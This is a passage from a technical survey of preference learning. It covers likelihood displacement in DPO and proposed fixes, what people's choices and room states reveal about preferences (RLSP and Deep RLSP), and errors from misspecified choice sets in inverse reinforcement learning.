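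In another experiment, with more serious consequences, Razin and colleagues tried to train two models to refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two completions per request, and a judge model labelled each completion as a refusal or not. A refusal always beat a completion that complied, and a reward model chose between two of the same kind. The models already refused most requests, so for over 70% of the prompts the comparison was between two refusals, with no completion that complied. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

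To find the pairs responsible, they derived a score from the model's internal representations of the two completions. Like the condition above, it subtracts the chosen completion's overlap with itself from its overlap with the rejected one. On UltraFeedback, groups of pairs with higher scores showed larger falls in the chosen completions' log-probability, while the number of edits separating the two texts was not a useful predictor. Training on only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more.

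Kim and colleagues offer a partly different account. After one step of training on a single pair, they saw the chosen completion become more probable and the rejected one less probable. Unrelated completions hardly changed, but one similar in meaning to the chosen completion became noticeably more probable. When they took one step on a whole dataset, many chosen completions lost probability, which they attribute to interference between pairs with related meanings. Razin and colleagues show that chosen completions can lose probability without such interference. Both findings can hold if a single pair can cause the loss when its completions are similar or training continues for long, and training on many pairs makes the loss more common.

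### Putting pressure back on unlisted completions

Several proposed remedies restore some of the downward push that DPO cancels. The simplest is to add supervised training on the chosen completions, which lowers every unlisted completion in proportion to its probability. The right amount is hard to choose. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that at common settings (a supervised weight of 1 and a β_DPO of 0.1), supervised training pushes the chosen completion up at least ten times as hard as DPO does. The model then moves far from the reference model, and the chosen completion's probability rises toward 100%.

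Cho and colleagues argue that displacement happens because the rejected completion dominates the loss. If the chosen completion has a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, taking a small amount of probability from the rejected one lowers the loss four times as much as adding the same amount to the chosen one. If the rejected one falls to 0.001 while the chosen one stays at 0.4, the ratio is 400. These ratios depend on measuring changes in probability, since a given change in log-probability affects the loss equally for either completion. But they are right that lowering the rejected completion's probability can bring the loss toward zero by itself, even if the chosen one becomes less likely, as long as the chosen one's probability stays above some fixed level.

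Their method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected completion's probability in the loss with a mixture:

λ × π(y_l | x) + (1 − λ) × π_ref(y_l | x)

The mixture can't fall below its second part, which limits how much the model can gain by suppressing the rejected text. As long as the loss falls at every step, the chosen completion keeps at least 1 − λ of its original probability, or half at the recommended λ of 0.5.

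In the model with separate scores, the mixture also pushes down the completions nobody compared, because the expected counts no longer cancel completely. At λ = 0.5, these completions start with half the downward push of supervised training, and the share rises towards all of it as the rejected completion's probability approaches zero. Cho and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per prompt, the loss is lowest when the chosen completion has a probability of 1. Every unlisted completion then has a probability of zero, however good it is. Bounded-DPO therefore prevents displacement by making a version of the closed-world assumption, although in practice training stops well short of this minimum.

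Cho and colleagues compared DPO and Bounded-DPO on four prompts with four possible answers each, two of which were left out of the preference data. DPO raised the probability of some of the omitted answers, and Bounded-DPO did not. They then trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 passes. The combined probability of the chosen and rejected completions declined steadily under DPO but stayed high under Bounded-DPO. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the small model scored 27.15 after Bounded-DPO and 25.25 after DPO, while a model with 7 billion parameters scored 74.28 and 72.73. On grade-school mathematics problems, the small model solved 29.95% after Bounded-DPO and 27.45% after DPO. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so differences of one or two points could be partly luck.

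Yang and colleagues' method, DPO-Shift, multiplies the rejected completion's term in the loss by a number f slightly below 1. In the model with separate scores, this restores a share 1 − f of the push on unlisted completions, or 5% at f = 0.95. Yang and colleagues prove that a step of DPO-Shift changes the chosen completion's log-probability, relative to a step of DPO, by an amount proportional to (1 − f) times the average overlap g_w·g_l. When the overlap is mostly positive, as on UltraFeedback, the chosen completion becomes more probable than it would after a DPO step. However, its margin over the rejected completion tends to shrink, and the corresponding term was negative for 81.7% of pairs. They recommend keeping f close to 1, and report better results than DPO on conversation benchmarks with Llama 3 and Qwen 2 models.

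Pipano and colleagues propose SquaredPO, which changes the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The ordinary penalty for a completion contains t log t, where t is the completion's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model. That expression is smallest at t = 0.37, which is why the solution to the restricted problem was so low. SquaredPO instead uses (log t)²/2, which is smallest at t = 1. The resulting loss divides β_DPO by t, so the restraint on a completion gets stronger as its probability falls.

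They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those of the model before training:

| Passes through the data | Win rate after SquaredPO | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline but hardly improved on the untrained model, so it may be stable partly because it changes the model little. It reduced displacement but didn't eliminate it. Of the chosen completions that lost probability in the first pass under DPO, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. Pipano and colleagues proved that a penalty with its minimum at 1 or above is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient. They also used standard DPO settings rather than tuning them for their own method.

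### Is the chosen or the rejected text more important?

Pan and colleagues derive what DPO learns from the two sets of texts. If the chosen and rejected completions for a prompt come independently from distributions π_w and π_l, the best-fitting model is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × (π_w(y | x)/π_l(y | x))^(1/β_DPO)

The formula holds whether or not raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. For a completion in neither set, the ratio is zero divided by zero, so the comparisons again leave it undetermined.

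Suppose the reference model writes three kinds of email, and let β_DPO be 1. The table shows what DPO learns from the same chosen emails with two different sets of rejected ones.

| Email | Reference model | Chosen set | Rejected set 1 | Result with set 1 | Rejected set 2 | Result with set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 50% | 60% | 50% | 60% | 20% | 82% |
| Curt note | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 70% | 7% |
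| Rude reply | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The first rejected set has the same mix of emails as the reference model's own output, so the two cancel out and the model learns to reproduce the chosen set. The second rejected set comes from a source that writes mostly curt notes and few rude replies. Trained against this set, the model writes more rude replies than curt notes, even though curt notes were three times as common as rude replies in the chosen set.

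Pan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the quality of the chosen completions matters most. They argue that two rejected sets can differ greatly without changing the result, if they differ only on texts that are rare in the chosen set. If gibberish is never chosen, its ratio of chosen to rejected frequency is zero whether it makes up 10% or 50% of the rejected texts. The argument doesn't extend to gibberish that appears in neither set, which gets no such penalty. Rejecting a kind of text for the first time can therefore matter much more than rejecting it more often, and how bad the example is matters little.

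Their experiments support the conclusion for the tasks they tried. Performance hardly changed when they varied the quality of the rejected completions and kept the chosen ones fixed, but it rose consistently when they improved the chosen completions and kept the rejected ones fixed. It also rose when they improved both and kept the gap between them constant, so the benefit of better chosen completions didn't come only from greater contrast.

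Kim and colleagues also improved the chosen completions. They sampled answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and used the one that a reward model scored highest as the new chosen completion. After training on these completions, the model won 52.7% of comparisons against one trained on the original data. After a second round, with answers sampled from the improved model, it won 58.6%, though this figure also reflects the extra round of training. Better chosen answers also widened the gap to the rejected ones, which could explain the gains, but Pan and colleagues' constant-gap experiment helps to rule that out.

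On the other hand, nothing in the formula itself favours the chosen set, since doubling a text's share among the chosen completions has the same effect as halving its share among the rejected ones. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, describe a case where the rejected set carries all the information. The chosen completions are just the reference model's own writing, with no improvement at all. To reach a target distribution π*, the rejected ones should come from

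π_l(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × (π_ref(y)/π*(y))^β_DPO

The rejected set should contain more of whatever the current model writes too often. If the target is the chosen set's split of 60%, 30% and 10%, and β_DPO is 1, the ideal rejected set for the reference model in the table is 37% apologies, 27% curt notes and 36% rude replies. Rude replies are far more common there than in the reference model's own writing, but apologies are still the largest group. If the rejected set contained only rude replies, the learner would have no evidence about how apologies compare with curt notes. So the ideal set includes good completions, and the model learns from the proportions.

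Won and colleagues prove that DPO then recovers the target exactly. It also did so in a simulation with a fixed list of options, where several rival methods did worse. But the formula is circular in practice, because sampling the rejected completions requires already knowing the target. It also assumes that the two sets together cover every possible text, so it doesn't solve the problem of unlisted completions.

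Other results suggest that rejected completions matter more than the fixed-chosen experiments indicate. Cho and colleagues' small Qwen model initially scored 17.07 on IFEval, then 23.03 after supervised training on the chosen completions alone, and 25.25 after DPO on the full pairs. Longer training could explain some of the gain from DPO, but the rejected texts were the only new data. In the safety experiment of Razin and colleagues, the chosen completion for most prompts was a refusal, as they wanted, yet the model became less safe. It became safer when they kept only the pairs whose completions differed most, usually a refusal and an answer that complied, so a good chosen completion isn't enough if the rejected one is too similar to it.

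Won and colleagues also question whether displacement is always a fault. They suggest that following general instructions requires a model to spread its probability over more kinds of answers, which necessarily takes some away from the chosen ones. To test this, they compared DPO with a variant that raises the probability of chosen completions and never raises that of rejected ones. Using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and two datasets, they found that on WildBench, a test of general instruction-following, the variant scored lower than DPO at any of four settings of β_DPO. On a second such test, the variant scored lower in seven of eight comparisons. But it did better overall on eight question-answering benchmarks, where there is usually one correct answer. The spreading explanation is less certain than the scores, because its central claim rests on a qualitative argument and one of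 the measurements behind it was so unstable that they marked it as a possible outlier.

### Comparing new completions during training

A developer can also turn unlisted completions into listed ones by having the model write new text as it learns. Pan and colleagues study a simple version in which the chosen completion is fixed and the current model writes the rejected one. They show that this amounts to supervised training on the chosen text. In the model with separate scores, each comparison adds 1 to the chosen completion's score and takes 1 from the rejected one's. If the model writes the rejected text, a completion with a probability of 0.25 is the rejected one a quarter of the time, so it loses 0.25 on average. At the start of training, when every comparison has the same weight, these are the changes that supervised training makes. The average losses are the expected counts again, so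 this method makes the same closed-world assumption as soft Q imitation learning.

The assumption isn't needed if a rater or a reward model judges the new completions, because a good one can then win. Kim and colleagues prove that repeated rounds of this kind succeed in a simplified setting where each completion is a single number and the right answer depends linearly on the prompt. After t rounds, the remaining share of the model's original error is

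β_DPO / (β_DPO + 2tσ₀²)

where σ₀ is the initial spread of its answers. With a β_DPO of 0.1 and a spread of 1, this is 4.8% after one round and 1% after five. The proof assumes that every possible answer has some chance of appearing in the comparisons and uses the exact best fit in each round, as if there were unlimited data. With language, a rater can only compare what some model or person has written, and an excellent answer that the model would write once in a billion attempts will almost certainly stay unlisted.

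## How can the present state of the world show what people avoided?

Comparisons and demonstrations take up people's time, and a learner gets little information from them about options that nobody compared or came near. People also leave evidence of their preferences, without trying to, in the rooms where they live. Shah and colleagues argue that people have already arranged such a room to suit their preferences, so a robot is more likely to spoil it by acting than by doing nothing. People tend to leave these preferences out of their instructions because they are used to having them satisfied. In *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) imagine a robot waiter that earns 1 point for every dish it serves. It has no reason to avoid knocking over the wine or tracking oil onto the furniture as it hurries to earn more points.

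### Why an unbroken vase is evidence

In the vase example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the shortest route. The robot has never seen her cross the room, but it can consider how likely the vase was to survive. Suppose Alice would have a 5% chance of breaking the vase at each step if she didn't care about it, and a 0.1% chance if she were careful. Over ten steps, the vase survives with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, if she is indifferent and 0.999¹⁰, or 99%, if she is careful. Finding it intact therefore favours care by about 1.65 to 1, and a robot that started with even odds would be 62% sure that Alice is careful. Over 100 steps, the probabilities are 0.6% and 90%, the ratio is about 153 to 1, and the robot would be 99% sure.

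This is the earlier calculation for an option that somebody passes up, repeated for each step, except that the robot has to guess how many steps there were.

The inference also depends on what would have happened without any effort from Alice. A neat row of shoes at the entrance is evidence that somebody wanted them there, because shoes don't line themselves up. But a vase gathers dust whatever Alice wants, so the dust isn't evidence of her preferences. Shah and Krasheninnikov imagine the robot trying out every possible reward function. Very few would lead Alice to keep a vase intact for long, so an intact vase leaves only those that give her a reason to. Nearly all would lead to a dusty vase, so the dust rules out almost none of them.

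### Adding up every possible past

Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), the method of Shah and colleagues, turns this reasoning into an algorithm. A history is a trajectory that ends in the present. The probability of the observed state s₀ under reward weights θ is the total probability of all the histories that could have led to it:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(τ | θ), summed over every history τ that ends in s₀

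The probability of a history is the probability of its starting state, multiplied at each step by the probability that Alice chose the action she took and the probability that this action led to the next state. RLSP uses the maximum causal entropy model for Alice's choices.

The learner looks for the weights that make s₀ most probable. The gradient of each history's probability is that probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so dividing the total by P(s₀ | θ) gives

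∇log P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(τ | s₀, θ) × ∇log P(τ | θ)

The last factor is the gradient that the learner would use if it had watched Alice follow that history. RLSP averages these gradients, weighting each one by the probability of its history given the observed state and the current reward weights.

Suppose Alice crossed the room once and had three equally good routes: over the bare floor, over a carpet, or through the vase. Stepping on carpet and breaking the vase each have their own weight, which starts at zero.

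| History | Probability before the robot sees the room | Probability given the intact vase | Gradient for carpet | Gradient for broken vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare floor | 1/3 | 1/2 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Carpet | 1/3 | 1/2 | +2/3 | −1/3 |
| Through the vase | 1/3 | 0 | −1/3 | +2/3 |
| Weighted sum, given the intact vase | | | +1/6 | −1/3 |

With the probabilities in the second column, the gradients would cancel out. The intact vase rules out the last history, so the remaining gradients push against breaking vases. They also push weakly in favour of carpets, because a liking for carpets would also explain why Alice didn't walk through the vase. In the experiments, RLSP likewise gave carpets a small positive weight.

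As in maximum-entropy IRL, two passes of dynamic programming save RLSP from listing every history. The backward pass computes the probability of each action and F(s), the expected feature counts from state s onwards. The forward pass runs from the earliest step to the present. For each state it keeps P(s), the probability that Alice would be there at that time, and G(s), the sum of the gradients of all histories leading there, each weighted by its probability. Every action adds

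f(s) + E[F(s′)] − F(s)

to the gradient of a history, where f(s) is the feature counts of the current state and s′ is the next one. This is how much the choice of action changed the features to be expected. It averages over the possible next states, so Alice gets no credit for a lucky outcome. At the end, the gradient is G(s₀)/P(s₀).

The method makes strong assumptions, which Shah and colleagues call unrealistic. The robot needs an accurate model of how every action changes the world, since otherwise it couldn't distinguish what Alice did from what would have happened anyway. Somebody has to write the list of features by hand, including one for broken vases. The world also has to be small enough for the computer to go through all its states.

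### Tests in small rooms

RLSP's inferred reward will usually favour leaving everything as it is, so a robot that followed it alone would often stand still. Shah and colleagues therefore gave the robot a specified reward that left out something Alice cared about, and added the inferred reward to it:

final reward = inferred reward + λ × specified reward

The researchers compared RLSP with three baselines. The first robot followed the specified reward alone. The second was also penalised for any change in the features of the room. The third used relative reachability, which penalises the robot for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. The researchers tuned the trade-off with the specified reward for every method. RLSP was given Alice's starting point.

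| Environment | Specified reward only | Penalty for changed features | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
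| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The vase room doesn't distinguish RLSP from the two penalties, since avoiding any change also saves the vase. The toy train is a harder test because it moves around a track by itself and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot with a penalty for changed features broke the train immediately, which kept its location from changing. RLSP inferred that broken trains are bad but put no weight on the train's location, because no preference about location would help explain the room.

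In the apple environment, the specified reward was zero everywhere. The basket was empty when Alice started and held two apples when the robot arrived. RLSP inferred that she wanted apples in the basket, and the robot picked more. Neither penalty gives a robot any reason to pick apples.

The battery environment had a train that stops after ten steps without a new battery, and one of the two spare batteries was already gone. The specified reward included keeping the train running in the easy version, but covered only reaching the door in the hard version. Both penalties treated using up a battery as damage. RLSP inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and delivered the second battery in both versions. But it also inferred that she disliked having batteries around, because the two preferences explain the state of the room almost equally well. The mistake did no harm here, but a robot that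 used this reward function in another house might get rid of the batteries.

### No occasion to break it

RLSP failed in one room, where the vase was far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal but on the robot's shortest route. It gave broken vases a weight near zero, so the robot walked through the vase.

An absence is evidence about preferences only if the person had an occasion to act. If an indifferent Alice had a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking the vase at each step, its survival for 100 steps would favour care over indifference by at most 1.01 to 1. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) later used the same room and described a weight near zero as the right answer, since the robot has hardly any evidence. If so, the mistake is in how the robot uses that weight. A weight near zero can mean that Alice doesn't mind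 or that the robot doesn't know, and a robot that plans with a single best estimate acts as if she doesn't mind in both cases. Shah and colleagues also tried a version that samples many plausible reward functions. It was slower and noisier, and they averaged the samples, but they suggest that a robot could use the full range to act cautiously or to ask Alice about features it is unsure of.

The failure disappeared when the robot didn't know where Alice had started and treated every starting state as equally likely. If she had started at the purple door, her shortest route would have gone through the vase. Suppose there is a 20% chance that she started there, and that an indifferent Alice would then have broken the vase half the time. She would leave it intact with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, so finding it intact favours the hypothesis that she cares about it by about 1.1 to 1. This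 is weak evidence, but even a small penalty for breaking the vase is enough to make the robot go around it if the detour is short.

Even with this repair, if Alice really did start in the far corner, the vase's survival is no evidence of what she wants. The robot avoids the vase only because it credits her with chances to break it that she never had. For the same reason, it would protect an ugly vase that she wouldn't miss. In the other rooms, uncertainty about the starting state mostly weakened the inferences. The penalty for broken vases shrank because Alice would have had no chance to break one from many of the possible starting points. The weight for apples also shrank, because the basket might already have held some. The mistaken inference that Alice liked carpets almost vanished, since the robot now considered many routes that didn't cross them.

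Some preferences leave no trace in human behaviour. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. People want it there, but they didn't produce it, and it remains in spite of what they do. A simulation of the past would contain oxygen whatever reward function people had, so Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP) would infer that they don't care about it. The researchers consider this a minor problem for household robots, but think it may become important for more capable AI systems.

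### The state as a choice among states

Jeon and colleagues, whose formalism treats the observed state as Alice's choice among possible states, compute its probability differently. Let R̄(s) be the average reward of the histories that end in state s, with each history counting equally. Then

P(s | r) = exp(β × R̄(s)) / Σ exp(β × R̄(s′)), summed over every possible state s′

In the rug world, this version recovered as much information as a physical correction or a spoken instruction. But its results can differ greatly from RLSP's when one state can be reached in many more ways than another.

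Suppose 99 routes leave the vase intact and one breaks it, the routes are otherwise equally good, and β is 1. RLSP gives an intact vase a probability of 99% if Alice is indifferent and 99.6% if she loses 1 point by breaking it, so an intact vase is almost no evidence that she cares. Jeon and colleagues' version takes an average, which removes the number of routes from the calculation. The probabilities become 50% and 73%, so an intact vase favours care by nearly 1.5 to 1, and would do so equally if half the routes broke the vase. RLSP's sum over histories is therefore safer when a learner's inference depends on whether Alice had an occasion to break something.

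### How long had people been there?

RLSP also has to assume how many steps Alice took before the robot arrived. If she took 10 and the robot assumes 100, it will treat the intact vase as 153-to-1 evidence when the correct ratio is 1.65 to 1. Shah and colleagues varied this assumption to find out how much it matters.

When the robot assumed too short a past, it learned little and relied on the specified reward, because one or two actions could have served many different goals. When it assumed too long a past, it still learned what to avoid but learned less about what to do. If Alice has had 100 steps to pick apples and has picked only two, she can't want them very much. The battery room was even harder to explain with a long past, because Alice would have had to wait until the 98th step to put the battery in.

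Shah and colleagues are somewhat reassured that a robot that overestimates the length of the past still tends to infer accurately what not to do. But none of their rooms contained a breakable object that Alice didn't care about. If one had, assuming too long a past would presumably have made the robot sure that she cared about it. Shah and colleagues also warn that people outside these small worlds make long, multi-stage plans, so a robot that assumes too short a past might see only part of a plan and infer a bad reward function.

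### When Alice wants something to change

The inferred reward explains why the room is as it is, but Alice usually gives the robot a task because she wants something to change. If her room is messy, the reward RLSP infers gives the robot no reason to clean it, even if she has just asked it to. If the two rewards are added together, the robot's behavior depends on λ, the weight on the specified reward. If λ is too low, the robot leaves the mess alone, and if it is too high, the robot breaks the vase while going to get the broom.

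Shah and colleagues also tried combining the specified reward with the one RLSP infers by making the specified reward the centre of the prior, which RLSP then updates on the state of the room. This performed about as well as adding the two rewards, or slightly worse. It also assumes, oddly, that the reward Alice was following before the robot came is probably close to the one she gave the robot. One would expect them to differ, since she had already had the chance to arrange the room herself.

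"Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" favors splitting the inferred reward into Alice's task, such as going to the black door, and the things she wanted to keep as they were, such as the vase. The robot could then ignore the task. A single state rarely reveals which part is which, but people with different errands tend to share a dislike of broken vases, so the learner might separate the two by comparing several people or the same person on different days. The split would also address the worry, raised by the apples example, that a robot able to infer tasks may carry them out instead of the one it was given. The robot could also ask Alice when the two rewards conflict.

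### Simulating backwards

A robot with many joints has too many possible states to go through them all. Deep RLSP, the method of Lindner and colleagues, therefore samples possible pasts by working backwards from the observed state. One neural network predicts the action that led to a given state, and another predicts the state before that action. The researchers train both networks on simulated movement, where they know the earlier states and actions.

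From the end of each backward simulation, the learner then simulates forwards, using the behaviour that its current reward function predicts. The gradient is

average feature counts going backwards − average feature counts going forwards

If the learner's current estimate is that Alice wants the vase broken, the backward simulations still contain an intact vase, because they start from the present state, where the vase is intact. In the forward simulations, the vase gets broken. This difference lowers the estimated reward for broken vases, and the weights stop changing once the two sets of simulations agree. The formula leaves out the correction for luck, which averages to zero and takes a lot of computation.

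Another network learns beforehand to encode each state as 30 numbers, the features, from which it can reconstruct the state. The reward is still a weighted sum of these features, because one state contains too little information to train a more flexible reward function, which could simply give 1 to the observed state and 0 to every other state.

In the small rooms, with the original hand-written features, Deep RLSP produced the same behaviour as RLSP. A simpler method, which uses the features of the observed state directly as the reward weights, failed in the vase room. The feature there was the number of broken vases, which was zero, so its weight was also zero. Counting unbroken vases instead would probably have fixed this. The full method doesn't depend on that choice, because it compares the zero with the number of broken vases it would otherwise have expected. In the battery room, the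 simpler method produced a reward that discouraged using up batteries.

The larger tests used simulated bodies. The researchers trained a policy on the true reward and gave Deep RLSP a single state from its behaviour, including the position and speed of each joint. They then trained a second policy on the reward that Deep RLSP inferred and scored it using the true reward. For comparison, GAIL received one full transition, including the action. Except for one set of results, the scores are averages over three runs.

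| Task | Policy trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Shortcut | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Two-legged "cheetah" running forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| The same body running backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| One-legged hopper, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

Deep RLSP learned something useful from one state in each task, but the shortcut did better in three of the four. Running seems to be so recognisable from a single moment that simulating the past adds little. The pendulum result is uncertain because its standard error, 299, was about as large as the score. The hopper result also depended on the scoring. When a fall ended the attempt, Deep RLSP scored 68 and GAIL scored 991, because GAIL's hopper mostly stood still while Deep RLSP's jumped and fell over.

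The full method had a clearer advantage with more unusual movements. From one state, it learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg, though the cheetah sometimes fell. It needed 50 states to closely reproduce a big forward leap. Lindner and colleagues judged these skills by watching videos, after an attempt to measure the similarity was inconclusive. They could simulate only ten steps into the past before errors in the backward models built up, and 30 steps gave worse results. The reward functions for these skills also worked poorly when policies optimised them for longer, producing erratic jumps or forward flips.

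These larger experiments tested whether a learner can work out what somebody was doing. They contained nothing like a vase, so they provide little evidence that the method can find out what people avoided in a complex environment. Lindner and colleagues expect that it can help robots avoid side effects, but they also list obstacles. Bob's room may be messy because he is too busy to clean it. The method also assumes that only one person affects a room, when most rooms are affected by several people who get in each other's way.

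### Recent robots and agents

Little work from 2025 and 2026 seems to have continued in this direction. Researchers use scenes as evidence of preferences, but mainly by looking for patterns in what is there. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025), a typical example, describes people's arrangements of household objects in terms of practicality, habit, similarity and common sense.

The closest robot study is Ramachandruni and Chernova's *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025). They had 72 people arrange household objects in places such as a pantry or a fridge, then tested whether programs could put the remaining objects where the same person had. Their method, which uses a language model, was given both the half-filled shelves and the person's earlier arrangements, and got 59% of placements right. A method given only the current shelves got 37%. Some of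 that gap may come from the language model rather than the extra information. Neither method models how the shelves came to be as they are, so a mug that somebody left in the fridge by accident can mislead the language-model method. A learner that simulated the past could allow for the possibility that nobody had wanted the mug there.

In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) instead gave language models records of a person's actions in three earlier episodes, along with an incomplete instruction such as "Prepare an apple". On rules about how to handle and store things, GPT-5.5's plans were on average 0.14 edits away from the correct one when the researchers told it the person's preference, and 2.41 edits away when it had to infer and state the preference first. So even with a record of the person's actions, the main difficulty was working out what the person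 wanted.

Agents that work with files and apps face a version of the vase problem. In *AURA* (2026), an agent estimates what a user needs beyond the literal question, then decides which hidden parts of the environment to check. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated requests with unstated requirements that the agent could discover by looking around. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the unstated requirements in 48.3% of the requests. The score is low partly because the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed. Newer models have since been released.

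One of their examples is a request to delete old documents to free up space, where a sensible agent would spare active projects and files without a backup. The test measures whether the agent checks for such things, not whether it can infer from the disk what this user wants to keep. That inference would depend on the user's habits. An old file is probably one they chose to keep if they regularly clear out their folders, but if they never delete anything, its survival is little evidence of what they want, as with the vase in the far corner.

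## What happens when the learner is wrong about the options people had?

A shop stocks two packs of peanuts. One has flashy packaging, while the other looks dull but costs less and contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. Freedman and colleagues use this example to introduce choice set misspecification, which occurs when the learner is wrong about the options the person was choosing among.

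The robot gets an obvious warning only if the person does something it had assumed was impossible. Freedman and colleagues suggest that it should then fall back on some safe behaviour. The shopper's choice of the flashy pack gives no such warning, because that pack is also on the robot's list of her options.

### Five kinds of wrong choice set

The robot's list can leave out options the person had (1), add options they didn't have (2), or do both (3). The best option across both lists, judged by the person's own reward function, can be one the person had (A) or one that only the robot's list contains (B). Freedman and colleagues combine these distinctions into five classes. The peanuts belong to class B2. There is no class B1, because a robot that only leaves options out can't list an option the person lacked.

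To compare the classes, the researchers simulated four 20-by-20 grids containing lava. A walker starts in one corner and has 35 steps to reach a goal in the opposite corner. The reward is a weighted sum of the lava on the route, reaching the goal, and a constant for every step. The robot knows the weight of the goal and has to infer the other two weights from a demonstration. The researchers listed every route that is optimal for at least one reward function, then drew the person's and the robot's choice sets from this list at random, six pairs per class in each grid. The simulated person always took the best route available, while the robot used the Boltzmann rule.

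They measured regret, meaning how much less true reward the robot gets than one that knows the person's real choice set. Regret can be negative, because assuming the wrong choice set sometimes leads to better behaviour. They also compared how spread out the two robots' beliefs were, to find out whether a wrong choice set makes a robot overconfident.

| Class | The robot's list | Did the person have the best option? | Mean regret | Typical confidence |
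|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out real options | Yes | 0.04 | Too high |
| A2 | Adds options the person lacked | Yes | −0.04 | Too low |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | −0.001 | Too high |
| B2 | Adds options the person lacked | No | 0.228 | Too low |
| B3 | Does both | No | 2.059 | Varies |

The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong list often made no difference to what the robot did. The mean for B3 comes from a few trials with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. With only 24 trials per class, the B3 mean has a standard error of about 1.3, so its size is very uncertain. The means for A1 and A2 are too small to distinguish from zero.

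The A classes do little harm because the person would have made the same choice from either list. If they already had the best option, they would have turned down the extra ones too. The robot wrongly believes they did turn them down, but its conclusions about their preferences can still be right.

### Learning the opposite

Suppose a person loses 1 point for every square of lava she crosses and has two possible routes, one crossing three squares and the other four. She takes the one with three. The robot assumes β = 1 and initially gives equal probability to a square of lava being worth −1 or +1 to her. With the correct list of her options, the robot would assign a 73% probability to her disliking lava. But if its list instead has routes with zero, one and three squares, her route is the worst on the list for anyone who dislikes lava, so the robot assigns a 96% probability to her liking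 it.

This is class B3, because the robot's list includes better routes that she couldn't take and leaves out the worse one that she avoided. If the robot also lists the four-square route, the case becomes B2, and the probability that she likes lava falls to 88%. In B2, a robot that assumed she never errs would find that neither preference explains her choice, since someone who liked lava would have crossed four squares and someone who disliked it would have crossed none. In B3, the same robot would see no problem, because liking lava explains her choice perfectly.

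In an example from Freedman and colleagues, a person prefers short routes with little lava but can choose only between two long routes that cross a lot of it. With a B2 list, the robot correctly infers that the person dislikes lava but wrongly infers that they like long routes. With a B3 list, on which the chosen route is the longest and has the most lava, the robot wrongly infers that the person likes both long routes and lava.

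The person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list only in B3. In the A classes, they chose the best option on both lists. In B2, the robot's list includes everything they could have done, so unless they had only one option, it includes something worse than what they did.

Adding a single option to the robot's list can also cause high regret. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people might if they take "goal" to mean the end of the trip. The robot's list also contained a route that avoided the lava but did not end at the goal. The person demonstrated a long route through lava to the goal, and the robot took this as a rejection of the safe route. The regret was 0.666, although the robot was less confident than it would have been with the right list.

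### When the errors cancel out

Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is exactly zero under certain conditions. Imagine that somebody picks two choice sets, X and Y, and tosses a coin to decide which is the person's and which is the robot's. Assume that the person would make the same choice, c, from either. Let R(X, c) be the true reward the robot earns if it infers from c using the set X, then acts on what it has learned. If X is the person's set and the robot assumes Y, the regret is

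R(X, c) − R(Y, c)

If the coin lands the other way, the regret is R(Y, c) − R(X, c), which is the same number with the opposite sign. Both outcomes are equally likely, so the regret averages to zero.

The theorem explains why the results for A1 and A2 mirror each other, since swapping the two sets turns one class into the other. Swapping them in A3 gives another case of A3, and the mean for A3 was almost zero. The proof fails for the B classes because a person who had the robot's options would have chosen differently.

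Real errors are unlikely to be this symmetrical. A robot that assumes shoppers notice everything in stock will overestimate their options far more often than it underestimates them. The theorem shows only that errors in opposite directions cancel out if they are equally common.

### Spilled coffee

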